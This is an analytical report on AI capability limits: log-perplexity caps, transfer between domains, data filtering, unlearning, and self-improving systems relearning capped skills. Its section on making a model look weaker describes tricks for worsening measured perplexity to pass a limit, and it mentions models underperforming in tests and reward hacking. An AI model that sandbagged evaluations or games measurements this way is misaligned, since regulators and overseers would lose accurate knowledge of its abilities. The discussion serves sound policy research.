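The models predict equally well, but under a limit of 0.70 per token the first would be legal and the second would not. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI staff replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens was not hard. Dividing the total error by bytes instead of tokens does remove the problem. But Davidmanheim objected more to the unfairness of a company proposing a common rule and leaving its rivals to explain why the rule needs correcting.

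Even a single company's figures can be based on different tokenizers. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The choice of test text causes more difficulty. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which other companies cannot use, and it admits that it used little text. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested this with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He compared code, web pages and a mixture of other text, all dating from after the models finished training. Scores on the three collections moved closely together, and his main result did not depend on which he used. This suggests that the objection to code is minor, at least for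 open models.

A common limit would still need a shared collection of new, secret text and an examiner who could run every company's base models on it. Companies usually keep base models private, so the examiner would need access inside the company or another way to verify that it was testing the real model.

The measure can also rank two models in the wrong order. *Perplexity* rewards justified confidence as well as correct answers, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model.

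- The first gives the right answer 60% on nine questions and 40% on one. It prefers the right answer nine times out of ten, and its average error is 0.55.
- The second gives the right answer 95% on eight questions and 40% on two. It prefers the right answer only eight times out of ten, but its average error is 0.22.

The second model has the better score because it is far more confident when it is right. Such reversals matter less when scores differ widely, but a legal limit would often have to separate models with nearly the same score.

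### Abilities that come after pretraining

OpenAI measured base models, before any post-training, so a company could obey a limit on log-perplexity and still make its models much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the models eleven months apart, so it could have obeyed a limit on loss for that whole period while capability rose by 22 points.

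OpenAI's longer record suggests the same. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and from teaching models to reason before they answer.

Ivanov estimated how much a limit would slow progress. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models that came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion weights. He then fitted the formula

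capability = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

where capability is the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and log-perplexity is adjusted for differences between token systems. The coefficient c shows how much capability rises each year if log-perplexity stays the same. It came out at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group were gaining 13.3 points a year, so models with a fixed log-perplexity improved about 52% as fast (35% to 75%).

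If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on log-perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Over five years, capability would rise by about 35 points instead of 67. The limit would then slow progress without stopping it, even if nobody ever raised the permitted score. Ivanov is not sure that the result carries over to closed models. Companies under a limit would also have reason to put more effort into post-training, which could raise the figure above 52%.

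Kaplan worries about this effect too, because a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. A model that learns from rewards may learn to get a high score without doing what people wanted. The limit could therefore lead to models that are less capable but harder to trust than they would have been without it.

The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's log-perplexity began to fall much faster but METR found no matching break in two general measures of capability, the Epoch index and its own METR Capability Index. Techkoll reports that METR staff offered a possible explanation in a preliminary note published on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to work through a problem in steps, and log-perplexity does not measure this skill. OpenAI's models may have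 improved mainly in this skill during some periods and mainly in prediction during others.

Supporters of the measure have a partial answer. Pachocki wrote of "perplexity and other measurements", so a limit could also cover scores after post-training. Raschka writes that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, post-training lets it use that knowledge, and the scaffold lets it apply the knowledge to tasks. If he is right, a fixed base model would eventually limit what post-training could add. But nobody knows when that would happen, and Ivanov's models showed no sign of it in 18 months.

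### Making a model look weaker

A developer subject to a limit on measured capability may want its model to seem less capable than it is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily make log-perplexity worse while hardly affecting the abilities it cares about.

In Ivanov's extreme case, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives some real text a probability of zero, so its log-perplexity is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable at everything that doesn't need the letter. A less obvious trick would be to halve every probability and give the other half to a meaningless symbol, which would add ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-perplexity. A model at 0.65, beyond Pachocki's range, would then score 1.34 and look worse than GPT-3.5. The company could restore the original model exactly by adding a short program that discards the symbol and doubles the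 other probabilities.

An examiner with full access could find that trick quickly, since the meaningless symbol would show up in every prediction. A model that a company had deliberately trained to predict certain kinds of text badly would be harder to detect. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage on a known set of text would be easy, but thinks log-perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives. Keeping the test text secret would help, as would checking whether a model's score was much worse than its abilities suggested. Models may also perform below their ability in tests even if no company trained them to.

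### Research that continues under the limit

Stein-Perlman and Kaplan object that a limit on trained models would create a software overhang, since research could continue while the limit was in force. Suppose a limit holds every model's log-perplexity at 0.70 for a year, during which research makes enough progress to have lowered it by 0.156. When the limit ends, the company could train a model that scores about 0.54. That step would be about two thirds as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

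For this reason, Stein-Perlman prefers compute caps, followed by lags before companies may use new models. Both restrict the research itself. But a limit on log-perplexity can also cover gains from better algorithms, which a compute cap misses. A METR staff member who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers log-perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If better algorithms let a company get 64 times as much out of a permitted training run, the run still complies with the compute cap, but the model's log-perplexity falls to the limit.

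The two kinds of limit could therefore work together. A cap on research compute would slow the build-up of unused methods, and a limit on log-perplexity would stop efficiency gains from producing ever stronger base models. A regulator would still need a separate rule for post-training, such as a limit on the compute for reinforcement learning or on the finished model's scores.

All these rules also need a condition for when development may continue. Stein-Perlman, like Westover, doubts that anyone can yet show that continuing is safe. If they are right, a gate at 0.70 would stay closed for a long time if applied honestly. Davidmanheim would instead stop all training until developers have agreed on the rules.

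## Whether gains in one domain raise ability in others

The limits described so far apply to capability as a whole. A domain-specific ceiling caps only one ability, such as designing pathogens, and would fail if progress in the permitted domains raised that ability too.

People who expect it to fail often run three claims together.

- Correlation: models that score higher in one domain also tend to score higher in others. Benchmark results for many models are enough to show this.
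- Transfer: training in one domain causes gains in another. To show this, researchers have to train a model in one domain and compare its scores in other domains before and after.
- General ability: a single underlying ability produces a model's results in every domain. If so, training in any domain should help all the others, and no developer could raise one ability alone.

If abilities in different domains were only correlated, a developer might keep a ceiling on one domain by leaving it out of training. That would not be enough if training in other domains also raised ability in the capped one. If a single general ability determined performance in every domain, a ceiling on one domain alone would be impossible, because the developer could hold that domain down only by holding down all of them.

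### How closely benchmark scores move together

Researchers often use principal component analysis to measure how strongly benchmark scores are correlated. They take a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks and find the weighted sum of scores, called the first principal component, that captures the most variation between models. If it captures 80% of the variance, one number per model reproduces most of the differences in the table.

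In 2024, Ruan and co-authors used such components in "observational scaling laws", which predict performance from the scores of existing models instead of from new training runs. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 within a category such as mathematics and 0.68 across categories, so it made little difference whether two benchmarks tested the same subject.

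Studies from 2026 mostly found larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70%. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used the most recent data, from a July 2026 leaderboard. The first component captured 79.4% of the variance among 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks for agents. These studies used different models and tests, so the differences between their figures mean little.

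A large first component is mostly another way of saying that scores are correlated. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With 12 benchmarks and Zhu's average correlation of 0.79, the calculated share is 81%, close to the measured share. The analysis therefore shows how strongly the scores are correlated but doesn't explain why they are.

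The pattern may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, and Zhu's larger and newer sample shows no comparable split.

### Correlation from a common cause

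Suppose three developers train models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. Each uses half for mathematics and half for biology, and every tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points in both subjects. The models score 20, 40 and 60 in each subject. Mathematics and biology scores are perfectly correlated, but mathematical training has contributed nothing to biology. A developer who left out the biology half would get a model that was good at mathematics but had no ability in biology.

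Better data, better algorithms and larger budgets can have the same effect as compute. Epoch AI warns that results depend heavily on the range of models compared, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

Researchers can try to remove a common cause statistically. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted scores for model size, and Zhu reports that this lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. Companies rarely publish the size of frontier models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The leading factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, with a wide 95% interval for the change, from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

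Neither adjustment isolates transfer. The remaining correlation could come from another common cause, such as how much each company spends on post-training. Zhu also points out that newer models are better, so adjusting for the date removes some real progress along with the trend.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, developers can only raise one underlying ability, so a better model is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. A ceiling on a single domain would be fairly easy to set in the contingent world but hopeless in the deep one.

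### Transfer without one general ability

Psychologists have argued about the same question since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He attributed this to a single general intelligence. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that overlapping tests could produce the same pattern without one. Krakauer applies this distinction to AI. A general factor summarises the models' scores, but showing that anything inside the models corresponds to it takes further evidence.

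In a simple example of Thomson's idea, 100 independent skills vary equally from model to model, and each test adds up a random 50 of them. Two tests share 25 of their 50 skills on average, so their correlation is about 0.5. With 12 such tests, the first component captures about 54% of the variance, even though the example includes no general ability.

In this example, training that adds one point to each of the 50 skills behind one test raises the score on that test by 50 points and the score on a typical other test by 25. If a capped ability uses many of the same skills as permitted ones, that overlap is therefore enough to defeat a domain-specific ceiling, even without a single general ability.

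### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of the base model Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers. The other learned by supervised training to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. Each row below except programming is an average of four benchmarks.

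| Test | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Programming (part of other reasoning) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics clearly improved other kinds of reasoning, but two thirds of that gain came from one planning test. The score on that test rose from 10.7 to 65.4, while the score on a test of medical questions rose only from 37.6 to 40.2. Training on mathematics may teach methods of reasoning that also help in medicine, but it presumably doesn't teach medical facts.

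Huan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning generalises much better than supervised training. Two studies from 2026 suggest that Huan's supervised model had too little training. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that reinforcement learning usually shows a model several attempts at each problem, while supervised training often shows it one. When they gave both methods the same total number of attempts, about 138,000 in the supervised case, supervised training generalised about as well.

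Their figures also show why such averages should be interpreted carefully. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a 7-billion-weight model's average from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 in general reasoning. It would be odd for training to help more outside its subject than within it. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%, about as well as guessing, and one supervised model scored 0.7%. Scores this low suggest that the models often gave answers in a form the grader could not read, so some of the apparent transfer is probably better formatting.

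In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models for eight passes over the same 20,000 worked solutions. Scores outside mathematics often fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting level. Stopping after one pass would have hidden the recovery. They also varied the training data for Qwen3-14B.

| Training material | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
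|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 |
| Mathematics, with full reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 |
| Mathematics, with only the final summary | 17.0 | 40.3 |
| Programming, with full reasoning | 60.3 | 66.9 |
| A number game, with full reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 |

Training on programming improved ability in mathematics 89% as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics improved ability in programming 60% as much as training on programming did. Even training on a toy game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, improved ability in mathematics about half as much as training on mathematics did.

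The summaries used the same problems and reached the same answers as the full solutions, but helped very little. Ren and colleagues infer that models learn general procedures, such as checking a step or going back after a mistake, from the full solutions. If so, a regulator couldn't prevent transfer by inspecting the subject of the training data. However, the full solutions came from a stronger model, so a system training on its own output might transfer less.

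Transfer also varied between models. The same mathematics training raised the 8-billion-weight Qwen3's score from 12.0 to 47.7 in mathematics but only from 29.1 to 31.0 in programming. Ren and colleagues think weaker models copy the length of the solutions without learning the procedures. If so, transfer would grow as models improved, making a domain-specific ceiling harder to maintain. However, InternLM2.5-20B doesn't fit this pattern. It started out worse than the smaller Qwen3 on both tests, yet gained 8.4 points in programming.

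How much a gain transfers also depends on the training domain. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning on one of six domains at a time, using 1,000 questions per domain. Practice with data in tables raised a model's score on simulating programs by 14.6 points, while practice in mathematics raised it by 5.0. Mathematics was among the domains that transferred least. Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest this is because base models have already seen so much mathematics and code that further practice only sharpens existing skills.

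### Learning from games

Games are a good test of transfer because they share almost no subject matter with the exams used to measure it. In *SPIRAL* (2025), language models played text-based games against themselves and improved on eight reasoning benchmarks, including mathematics and graduate-level science. These models improved more than models trained to imitate 25,000 expert game records. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that handles both images and text. After reinforcement learning on the arcade game Snake and a puzzle about rotating objects, the model did better on visual mathematics problems and on questions from many academic subjects.

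Some reasoning habits transferred from games to mathematics better than others. In *SPIRAL*, case-by-case analysis was about as common in the model's mathematics (71%) as in its games (72%), but expected-value calculation fell from 78% in games to 28% in mathematics. *Stratagem* (2026) warns that ordinary self-play can teach rules that are useless elsewhere, such as "King beats Queen", and proposes rewarding the kinds of reasoning that carry over. A developer trying to keep a domain-specific ceiling might instead want a training method that favours rules that don't carry over.

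### New skills or existing ones

A model's score can rise in an untrained domain because training taught it something useful for that domain, or because training brought out an ability the base model already had. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for the second explanation in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained a 4-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts, either mathematics problems with checked answers or ordinary chat requests scored by a reward model.

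Training on mathematics raised the model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 58.5 to 82.9, and training on chat raised it to 82.3. Chat training also improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. If the programming gain came from mathematical skill, chat training should have helped much less. Most of the gain in mathematics and programming came within the first 1,000 prompts, which is very little material for learning a new subject.

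The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which training on ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. The model can hardly have learned the content of those examples, so it probably learned to write out its reasoning.

Better formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement. Yin and colleagues found that, on one mathematics test, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while formatting errors were below 2% to begin with. The training subject also mattered more for conversation. On a benchmark of open-ended requests, the model's score rose from 4.3 to 29.9 after training on mathematics and to 61.2 after training on chat.

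A regulator setting a ceiling could allow for ability that was already there by testing models after post-training, because that ability can be brought out only once. New skills, however, could go on accumulating for as long as training continues. These experiments compare models before and after a single short training programme, so they can't show how much transfer remains after years of training.

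### Uneven ability within one model

A frontier model can be better than another in one domain and worse in a second, which wouldn't happen if one general ability determined everything. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 on the index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, led a benchmark covering 11 valuable kinds of work but was weak at software engineering.

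Epoch AI found a broader version of this pattern in its principal component analysis. A small second component, only borderline significant, distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

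The gap can be larger in real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported 65% for each model's predecessor. If the two rounds are comparable, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about eight points higher than its predecessor on the index but was no better at this work.

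That could mean skill at benchmarks transfers poorly to work. It could also mean the index overrated the newer model, because developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks, as Hong and colleagues note. The tasks come from one organisation, so the gap may differ elsewhere.

Such gaps can exist even when scores are strongly correlated. Zhu predicted a model's score on each of the four work-related benchmarks from its average score on the others. The predictions explained 77% of the variance but were typically off by almost half a standard deviation. A regulator who inferred a capped ability from a general index would often be wrong by that much, so the capped ability needs its own test.

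Specialised systems show most clearly that a developer can make a system excel in one domain without raising its ability in others. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, and AlphaFold predicts protein structures but can't write text. These systems are weaker evidence about language models, which learn from text on many subjects before anyone specialises them.

General models have not made specialised ones obsolete. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. But the biologists use language models for tasks such as reviewing literature, writing and coding, so this doesn't show that these models can do AlphaFold's job.

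### How much transfer would defeat a ceiling

Let C be the current level of the capped ability and L its ceiling. Suppose each point gained in the permitted domains adds a fraction t of a point to the capped ability. After a permitted gain of G points, the ceiling holds only if

C + t × G ≤ L

so the permitted domains can gain at most (L − C) / t points. Suppose the capped ability stands at 40, the ceiling is 60, and permitted abilities rise by 10 points a year.

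| t | Permitted gain before the ceiling breaks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 points | 4 years |
| 0.34 | 59 points | 6 years |
| 0.05 | 400 points | 40 years |
| 0.01 | 2,000 points | 200 years |

Ren and colleagues' results imply values for transfer from mathematics to programming of 0.34 in the larger Qwen3 model and 0.05 in the smaller one. These values are only illustrative, because both tests stop at 100%, a point on one is not equivalent to a point on the other, and programming is not the ability that a regulator would most want to cap. Their closest test to a dangerous domain was a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Mathematics training raised the larger model's score on these questions from 44.1% to 63.3%, but designing a pathogen takes much more than answering exam questions.

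For any constant t above zero, the capped ability eventually exceeds its ceiling if the permitted abilities can rise without limit. Weak transfer from many domains also adds up. If 20 permitted domains each gain 10 points a year and each has a t of only 0.02, the capped ability rises by 4 points a year and reaches its ceiling in five years.

The ceiling can hold if t falls fast enough. Suppose t is 0.5 for the first 10 points of permitted gain and halves for each further 10. The capped ability then rises by 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, so its total gain never exceeds 10. Yin and colleagues' finding that most gains come early fits this pattern within one base model. But a better base model could start the process again at a higher level. If Pachocki is right that most capability comes from better prediction, each new base model would also tend to improve in the capped domain directly. A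 developer would then have to remove the knowledge behind the capped ability at least as fast as training restored it.

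## Whether one domain can be held down while others rise

The argument that a domain-specific ceiling cannot last has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Training in the permitted domains strengthens skills that the capped domain also uses.
2. A system can relearn what it lacks from data, tools or experiments.
3. A self-improving system keeps learning.
4. The capped ability therefore passes its limit eventually.

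The conclusion also depends on transfer not fading before the capped ability reaches its limit. "Eventually" could mean next year or a century from now, which matters a great deal to anyone whose main aim is to gain time.

### What permitted training teaches

Testing the first premise requires a model that has never learned the capped skill. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained several chess models only on games in which neither player ever gives check, so the models never saw anyone respond to an attack on the king. When shown positions with a check, these models ranked the human player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, almost as often as models trained on ordinary games (68–71%).

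The models were worse at telling which replies were legal. Marosi and Antal tested them on pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, where the move that was legal in one position was illegal in the other. A model that ignored the board would never get both right. The smallest model preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93–97% for ordinary models. The models had learned much of the skill from chess without checks, and the largest had learned more of it than the smallest.

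Other skills gain far less from permitted training. Marosi and Antal also trained a model on molecules written as strings of characters, but left out the training signal for the digit that closes a ring of atoms. The model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.04%. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which language models were trained on text from before 1931, before digital computers existed. After seeing a few example Python programs, these models could write only simple one-line programs or make small changes to the examples, although they slowly improved with scale.

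But a model that scores low on a skill may still be close to learning it. Two training steps after Marosi and Antal restored the missing signal, the molecule model gave the correct digit a probability of 36%. They also compared 207 training runs in which the models started with almost none of the withheld skill. The starting score predicted which of two models would need less training to learn the skill only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. How well an ordinary model with the same general ability performed the skill was a better guide, right 85% of the time. A regulator who tests only the capped ability could therefore miss how close a model is to acquiring it.

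In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm gave the pre-1931 model and a twin trained on web text the same additional training on 100,000 records of software work. The pre-1931 model then solved 4.5% of a set of real software problems, and the twin solved 5.8%. Both scores are low and the difference is within the margin of error, so this is weak evidence that training without text from after 1930 made little difference.

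The first premise therefore holds in a modest form. Training in the permitted domains often does not produce the capped skill, but it prepares a model to learn that skill quickly.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep an ability down by removing text about it before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering out biological knowledge related to weapons. A keyword list flagged documents, and in one version a classifier decided which flagged documents to keep in the last phase of training. The stricter version removed 8.4% of pretraining documents. On questions about related but fairly harmless knowledge, the filtered models with 6.9 billion weights did no better than guessing when they could not compare the answer options. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as an unfiltered model.

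Researchers have found effects of very different sizes. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) filtered a model's pretraining data and lowered its score on a test of weapons-related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on other tests.

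Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that removing individual words and phrases from training data suppressed a capability much more than removing whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous domain. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Removing words and phrases slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but did not noticeably affect its knowledge of subjects further from medicine.

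If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, it makes up the factor of 7,000 in only 3.3 years. The delay could be longer, because the factor rose with model size in Rathi and Radford's tests. They warn that the trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

Marosi and Antal worked out how much such leaks matter. Let f be the share of a skill's training signal that remains after filtering, and let the odds be the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. For chess models with the same general ability,

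odds after filtering = f × odds with full training + (1 − f) × odds with none

Suppose a fully trained model is right 90% of the time (odds of 9) and a model with no training in the skill is right 50% of the time (odds of 1). If the filter misses 10% of the signal, the odds are 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, and the model is right 64% of the time. Even a perfect filter leaves it at 50%, because the model learns that much from the rest of the data. The formula also worked fairly well for a model's knowledge of capital cities, but less well for several other skills.

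Leaks are hard to prevent. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection to remove anything written after 1930, but the resulting model could still give some details of the Second World War.

Filtering seems to work best on knowledge that comes from a small part of the data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering suppresses scientific facts better than tendencies such as toxic language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. General methods of reasoning would be even harder to filter out, since a model can learn them from almost any document that contains an argument.

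Developers already use filtering. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

Anthropic also experimented with selectively reducing the cybersecurity ability of a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.7, during training, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judges the model's cybersecurity ability to be similar to its predecessor's, although the new model was more capable overall. This is the closest real example of what a domain-specific ceiling requires, and it is notable because coding and hacking share many skills. But it covers only one step between models, and Anthropic already had a model that was more capable at cybersecurity, Claude Mythos Preview.

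### Relearning what the filter removed

The second premise concerns what happens after a filtered model resumes learning. The models in *Deep Ignorance* still lacked most of the filtered knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But 300 million tokens is only 0.055% of the models' pretraining data, and a developer whose system keeps improving itself can train it on far more.

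Marosi and Antal tested longer retraining. They filtered out 97% of the text about Rust, a programming language, and trained a model with 7 billion weights on the rest. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model with the same general ability. After they restored the missing text, the model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the training that a new model would have needed to reach the same accuracy. At the start, 18% of the short Rust programs the filtered model wrote compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. After further training equal to 13% of the original amount, 37% of the filtered model's programs compiled, compared with 41% of the unfiltered model's.

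Relearning also became cheaper as a model's general ability rose. Suppose the aim is for a chess model to perform a withheld skill correctly half of the time. Marosi and Antal's results imply roughly these costs, as a share of the training that a new model would need:

| How often an ordinary model with the same general ability is right | Cost of relearning |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 73% | 3% |
| 88% | 0.3% |

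With each row, the ordinary model's odds rise by a factor of about 2.7 and the cost falls by a factor of about ten. The cost fell at a similar rate for web text and more slowly for molecules.

Filtered models therefore fall further behind unfiltered ones as both improve, but they also become easier to bring up to the same level. So the permitted progress that makes a system valuable also makes its ceiling easier to break. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but to fail as models improve (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*).

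### Unlearning

A developer can also train a finished model to lose an ability, which researchers call unlearning. This is much cheaper than filtering the training data because the developer doesn't have to pretrain a new model. But unlearning tends to suppress an ability without removing what the model learned, so the ability comes back more easily.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering the training data with a leading unlearning method. Among their largest models, the one trained without medical words and phrases needed 13 times as much further training to gain medical ability as the unlearned one needed to regain it. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as models that had learned and then lost it. The difference was smaller for grammar in web text, where unlearning had removed less of the skill.

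An unlearned ability can even return when nobody tries to restore it. In one of the chess tests, models that had unlearned how to respond to check regained most of the skill within 12 steps of ordinary training, although none of those steps trained them on replies to check. Models that had never learned the skill barely changed. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same contrast when they continued training on unrelated text. The suppressed knowledge returned quickly after unlearning but not after filtering.

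This makes unlearning a particularly poor ceiling for a system that trains itself, because the system could accidentally undo the limit by training on something else.

### Facts, reasoning and physical work

In these retraining experiments, researchers gave the missing material back to the model. The best objection to the second premise is that others may not be able to do this, because good data on a dangerous subject may be secret, expensive or nonexistent. O'Brien and colleagues note that even the fairly harmless stand-in data and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

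How well filtering training data caps an ability depends on how much of that ability the system could work out by reasoning. Filtering limits the knowledge in a fixed model, but a self-training loop produces new data. A system that was never trained on Pythagoras's theorem could derive it, confirm the proof with a proof checker, and train on the result. It could not work out by reasoning alone how many people live in a certain town or how long a newly made alloy lasts under load, because somebody has to count the people or test the metal.

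Luuk uses this difference to argue that governments should restrict what AI systems know and what they can do, and worry less about limiting their intelligence. Luuk defines a system's accessible knowledge as what it can read with its initial permissions. To learn more, it has to run experiments or gain new permissions, and people can control both. Luuk recommends that designers "put physics in the loop", so that important steps require slow tests in the real world.

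Withholding facts has two weaknesses, however. First, a system may be able to look them up. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model with a search tool lacks only what the tool cannot find. Second, facts leave traces in other text. When Marosi and Antal taught the names of capital cities to a model that had never trained on them, it learned the true capitals with a twelfth of the data it needed for a shuffled list. A new model needed almost the same amount of data for both lists. The first model had apparently learned a good deal from the permitted text about which city belonged to which country.

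A ceiling on designing pathogens is more likely to hold than a ceiling on hacking. Making a pathogen requires materials, laboratory skill and measurements, and a self-training loop can't produce any of these from text. Hacking takes place on computers, where a system can try an attack in a test environment and see at once whether it worked. Both abilities mix facts with reasoning, so this is a difference of degree.

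### Stopping the learning in one domain

The third premise is that a self-improving system keeps learning, but a developer could try to stop it from learning in one domain. Some self-improvement loops level off on their own, especially when a model grades its own answers. Otherwise, the developer could freeze the model's weights, filter the data the system produces, or withhold any verifier for the capped domain.

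Freezing the weights stops self-training, but it also prevents most of the permitted progress in other domains. The system can still keep notes, and if it can use a passage it has never seen before, it can use those notes in its next task.

Filtering the system's own output requires a way to recognise dangerous material. Rathi and Radford trained their classifiers with labels from models far more capable than the ones they were filtering for. They point out that such a gap becomes harder to find as models grow, and a frontier system may have no more capable model to label its output. Their classifiers also detected text about medicine, which isn't always the text that improves medical ability. In the transfer experiments, practice with a number game raised mathematics scores, and a filter for mathematical subjects might have missed the game.

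Withholding the verifier, which tells the system whether its attempts succeeded, is more promising. In biology, keeping the system away from laboratories would remove much of this feedback, though people could still run its experiments and report the results. In programming, the same compiler and tests check both permitted and forbidden work, so withholding them would hold back both.

The argument is therefore strongest for abilities that depend on reasoning and whose results a computer can check. A limit on abilities that depend on scarce facts and physical work might last a long time if people keep enforcing it.

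### AI research as the capped domain

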